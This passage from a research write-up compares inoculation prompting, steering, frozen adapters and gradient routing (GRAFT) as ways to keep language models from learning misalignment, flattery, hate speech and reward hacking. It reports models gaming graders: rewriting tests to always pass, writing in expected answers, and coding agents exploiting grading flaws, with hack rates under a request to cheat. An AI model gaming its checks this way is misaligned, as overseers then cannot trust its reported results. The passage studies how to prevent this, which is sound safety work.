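The team tested the method in nine setups, using models from five families with up to 70 billion parameters. Each setup paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one, the model learned from reckless advice on extreme sports that the team had translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. Other setups paired technical vocabulary with misalignment from bad financial advice, or capital letters with hate speech.

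Averaged over the nine setups, the frozen adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more than prompts or steering did, but it also kept less of the wanted trait. The confidence intervals were wide and the results differed greatly between setups, so the size of the adapter's advantage is uncertain. Three setups used traits that a prompt can't reliably bring out, which put inoculation prompting at a disadvantage. The four misalignment setups may have favoured prompts and steering, because the researchers reported the best of three prompts and the best of three steering vectors but trained only one frozen adapter.

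One of the three difficult setups tested a new ability. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its place in the word. The goal was for the model to learn to speak French but not to use the cipher. The model could not already use the cipher when instructed to, so an inoculation prompt describing the cipher could not elicit it, and the model began to learn it. With the frozen adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the fine-tuning data contained no unencoded French words. This is the closest any of these comparisons comes to containing knowledge. However, the model learned the cipher only weakly even after unprotected training, when its decoded French scored a little above 0.20 out of 1.

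In one of the other two difficult setups, the model refused to produce hate speech, and in the second, it had never learned to follow instructions reliably. The frozen adapter worked in both, but it only partly suppressed flattery, the trait in the second setup.

The team also looked for unexpected triggers, which are prompts that bring out the trait without asking for it. In three setups, it tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, used its keywords innocently, or gave the model a job related to the training data. All four kinds brought out the trait in models trained with inoculation prompts, consistent with Dubiński and colleagues' findings. In models trained with the plain frozen adapter, none raised the trait above the original model's level. The researchers think this is because the adapter is absent at deployment and no prompt can restore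 it.

An automated search had the same result. Another language model held 20 conversations with each of several trained models in two of the setups, trying to draw out harmful answers. The team then tested the most successful prompts on every model. In the models trained with frozen adapters, these prompts did not raise misalignment significantly above the original model's level. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a search can miss triggers. Prompts that openly requested the trait still brought it out, and did so to a lesser extent even in models trained only on harmless examples. The team suspects that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals whichever method is used.

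To recover more of the wanted trait, the researchers added a gate to each layer. For each token, the gate scales the components of the frozen adapter by numbers between 0 and 1, so training can turn the adapter down where it doesn't help. In another version, turning the frozen adapter down also turns the new one up. That version kept about as much of the wanted trait as unprotected training did and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as steering. But it left clear triggers in two of the three setups, though they were weaker than those left by inoculation prompts. The simpler gate fell between this version and the plain adapter on both measures, so the methods that kept more of the wanted trait also left more triggers.

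### Prompts and steering in the arithmetic game

Ward and colleagues tested inoculation prompting and preventative steering in the arithmetic game where the model could earn its reward by changing the test. They tried several prompts and reported the strongest. Some prompts told the model to rewrite the test so that it always passes, and others only said this was acceptable. They used the monitor to help choose candidate prompts, but not in training. They computed the steering vector from hacked and honest attempts, at the layer where adding it produced the most hacking.

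Inoculation prompting and steering both reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both left the model worse at the game than GRAFT did. The comparison was slightly uneven because the team tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT and steering, but used the same rate for inoculation prompting as for training with no intervention.

Inoculation prompting has a weakness in reinforcement learning. The prompt is present while the model writes its attempts, so a model told to cheat may write more hacks and fewer honest solutions for training to reinforce. This could explain why the model trained with inoculation prompting was less skilled at the game. It would also fit the finding that inoculation prompting tied with GRAFT when only half of the prompts allowed hacking. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model can keep practising the real task on the unhackable prompts even if it always hacks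 on the others. GRAFT may therefore offer little advantage over a good prompt when most training tasks are hard to hack.

The difference was larger when the trained models were tested on other programming tasks. The table compares the models on the hackable LeetCode puzzles and on HumanEval, with one kind of hack for each.

| Model | Wrote in expected answers, LeetCode | Used tests that always pass, HumanEval | Task performance, LeetCode |
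|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.8% | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| No intervention | 31.2% | 26.3% | 19.5% |
| Preventative steering | 34.7% | 13.6% | 19.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23.0% | 4.4% | 26.3% |
| GRAFT without routing | 19.1% | 1.2% | 29.0% |
| GRAFT | 7.6% | 0.2% | 31.3% |

Steering did not protect against written-in answers, and inoculation prompting protected only partially. The 23.0% for inoculation prompting is an average over three training runs with a standard error of 7.8 points, so its exact gap to GRAFT is uncertain.

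GRAFT also had an advantage over the prompts and the steering vector, because its anchor puzzles came from LeetCode and trained it on honest solutions to this kind of problem. Training on those puzzles alone reduced the rate of written-in answers to 7.2%. But GRAFT without routing was trained on the same puzzles and still wrote in the answers 19.1% of the time, so the masks made a difference too. An inoculation prompt combined with the anchor puzzles might have done better than 23.0%, but the team did not try this.

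### A coding agent that is asked to cheat

The largest test of GRAFT used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Ward and colleagues took the examples from Terminal Wrench, a collection of multi-step tasks for coding agents and leading language models' attempts at them. Half of the training attempts were honest, and half passed by exploiting a flaw in the grading code.

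To imitate an expensive monitor that catches few hacks, the team labelled a random 20% of the hacked attempts. These made up a tenth of the training set. The rest was unlabelled, and about 44% of it was hacks. GRAFT treated labelled and unlabelled attempts as it does in reinforcement learning, except that a random 1% of the unlabelled ones, some of them hacks, served as anchor data. The team considered hacks in the anchor data acceptable because the examples are fixed in supervised training, so a few bad ones can't lead the model to write more of them.

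The comparison included two inoculation prompts. One was a short paraphrase of the instruction that had produced the hacked attempts, and the other, from MacDiarmid and colleagues' work at Anthropic, described hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in the training environments. The team also tested an inoculation adapter trained on the labelled hacks and then frozen, filtering that removed only the labelled hacks, and gradient reversal on those hacks. The ideal case was perfect filtering, in which a model was trained with every hack removed.

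The team then gave each model 99 new tasks with exploitable graders and up to 64 steps to solve each. An attempt counted as correct if it passed the grading code and a language model judge did not flag it as a hack.

In half of the evaluation, the prompt asked the model to cheat. It described the model as an authorised tester whose role was to find a way past the grader without doing the work. If there was none, the model was to report that instead of solving the task normally.

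The model trained with GRAFT did not hack on any task under this prompt. The untrained model and the one trained with perfect filtering each hacked on about 30% of tasks, and the one trained with GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks correctly as the perfect-filtering model. The team read the GRAFT model's attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly.

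Without the request to cheat, all the methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, except for training with no intervention and filtering out only the labelled hacks. GRAFT without routing stayed below 5% and solved more tasks than GRAFT, so an ordinary evaluation did not reveal that the model trained without routing would hack on 80% of tasks when asked.

Each method was trained only once, and the test with the request used one attempt per task. Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The differences between 0%, 30% and 80% are too large to be explained by chance in which tasks were chosen, but another training run could give different numbers. The labels covered a random sample of the hacks, which is an easier case than a monitor that consistently misses certain kinds of hack.

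Surprisingly, GRAFT's model hacked less than the untrained one. Perfect filtering, which trained on honest solutions alone, left the rate at about 30%, so honest examples probably don't account for the drop. Overshoot may explain it, as the constructed network from the section on absorption can illustrate. Let the output b + f be the tendency to hack, with a target of 1 on labelled hacks and an average target of 0.44 on unlabelled attempts. With a tenth of the examples labelled and their updates to f doubled, the output settles at about 0.5. Because this is above 0.44, unlabelled attempts keep pushing both weights down, while labelled hacks keep pushing f up. As a result, f rises and b falls for as long as training continues, and b alone would give a tendency below zero. Nobody has checked whether this happens in the real model.

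A developer may not want a model to ignore a request to cheat. For example, a company looking for flaws in its own grading code has a good reason to make this request, and a model that solves the task honestly has not followed the instruction. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a disposition effectively.

The constructed network also shows how GRAFT could have done better than the frozen inoculation adapter. If f is frozen at 0.9, b has to learn the remaining 0.1 alone. If f can also change, the two weights each learn half of the remaining 0.1, and b ends at 0.05. So with the same labels, an adapter that keeps learning may leave less for the retain weights to learn.

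### What each method needs and where it fails

Gradient routing and control tokens require someone to identify at least some of the bad examples in the training data. An inoculation prompt can go on every example, but the developer has to know what the unwanted behaviour is and describe it well enough to bring it out, which can be hard with realistic data. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple prompts that worked in toy settings did not prevent misalignment in models fine-tuned on realistic reward hacks, and that only prompts close to the one used to generate the data did.

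The table includes the results from earlier sections. The first row covers conditional training, and the last covers the methods for removing knowledge during pretraining.

| Method | Who must recognise the bad data | What ties the behaviour to the tag or parameters | What can restore the behaviour | Good learning that is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control token | A classifier that scores all the text | Contrast between text with good and bad tokens | The bad token or persistent adversarial prompts | Some ability to write working code |
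| Inoculation prompt | Nobody has to label examples, but the developer must be able to describe the behaviour | The prompt already brings out the behaviour | The prompt, similar prompts or even its negation | Wanted traits that come to depend on the prompt |
| Preventative steering | Nobody has to label examples, but the developer needs examples of the trait and its opposite | The vector already pushes the model towards the trait | Not clearly established | Harmless traits in the same data, at high strength |
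| Inoculation adapter | Nobody has to label the real data, but the developer needs separate examples of the trait | The frozen adapter already produces the behaviour | Direct requests, with few other triggers found | More of the wanted trait than with a prompt |
| GRAFT | A monitor that catches some of the hacks | Flagged hacks change only the forget adapter, which has to help with the missed ones too | Asking did not restore it in the one test, and nobody has tried retraining | Skills stored in the forget adapter, and perhaps obedience to legitimate requests to hack |
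| SGTM and GRAM | A classifier that catches some of the documents | Labelled text changes only the forget parameters, or mostly those in GRAM | Retraining on enough text, or the missing facts in a prompt | Knowledge of neighbouring subjects |

The entries for control tokens and for routing come from different experiments. No published study appears to have trained one model with arbitrary control tokens and another with gradient routing on the same data. Anthropic compared GRAM with unlearning and with adapters on a filtered model. Ward and colleagues included an unrelated instruction to follow Python's style guide among their candidate prompts, but reported results only for the strongest prompt.

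The neutral prompts that Grant and colleagues tested are a poor substitute for input tags, because the training data had no untagged good examples to contrast with the prompted ones. Conditional training provides that contrast and worked well in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. A fair test would give routing and tagging the same corpus and the same incomplete labels, then measure the unwanted behaviour in ordinary use, under adversarial prompts and after retraining. Routing should have the advantage for dangerous knowledge, because it lets the developer delete the part of the network that holds the knowledge, and tagging does not. The result for dispositions is harder to predict, because a tag that the network has seen throughout pretraining might control behaviour well enough for ordinary use and would be much easier to add.
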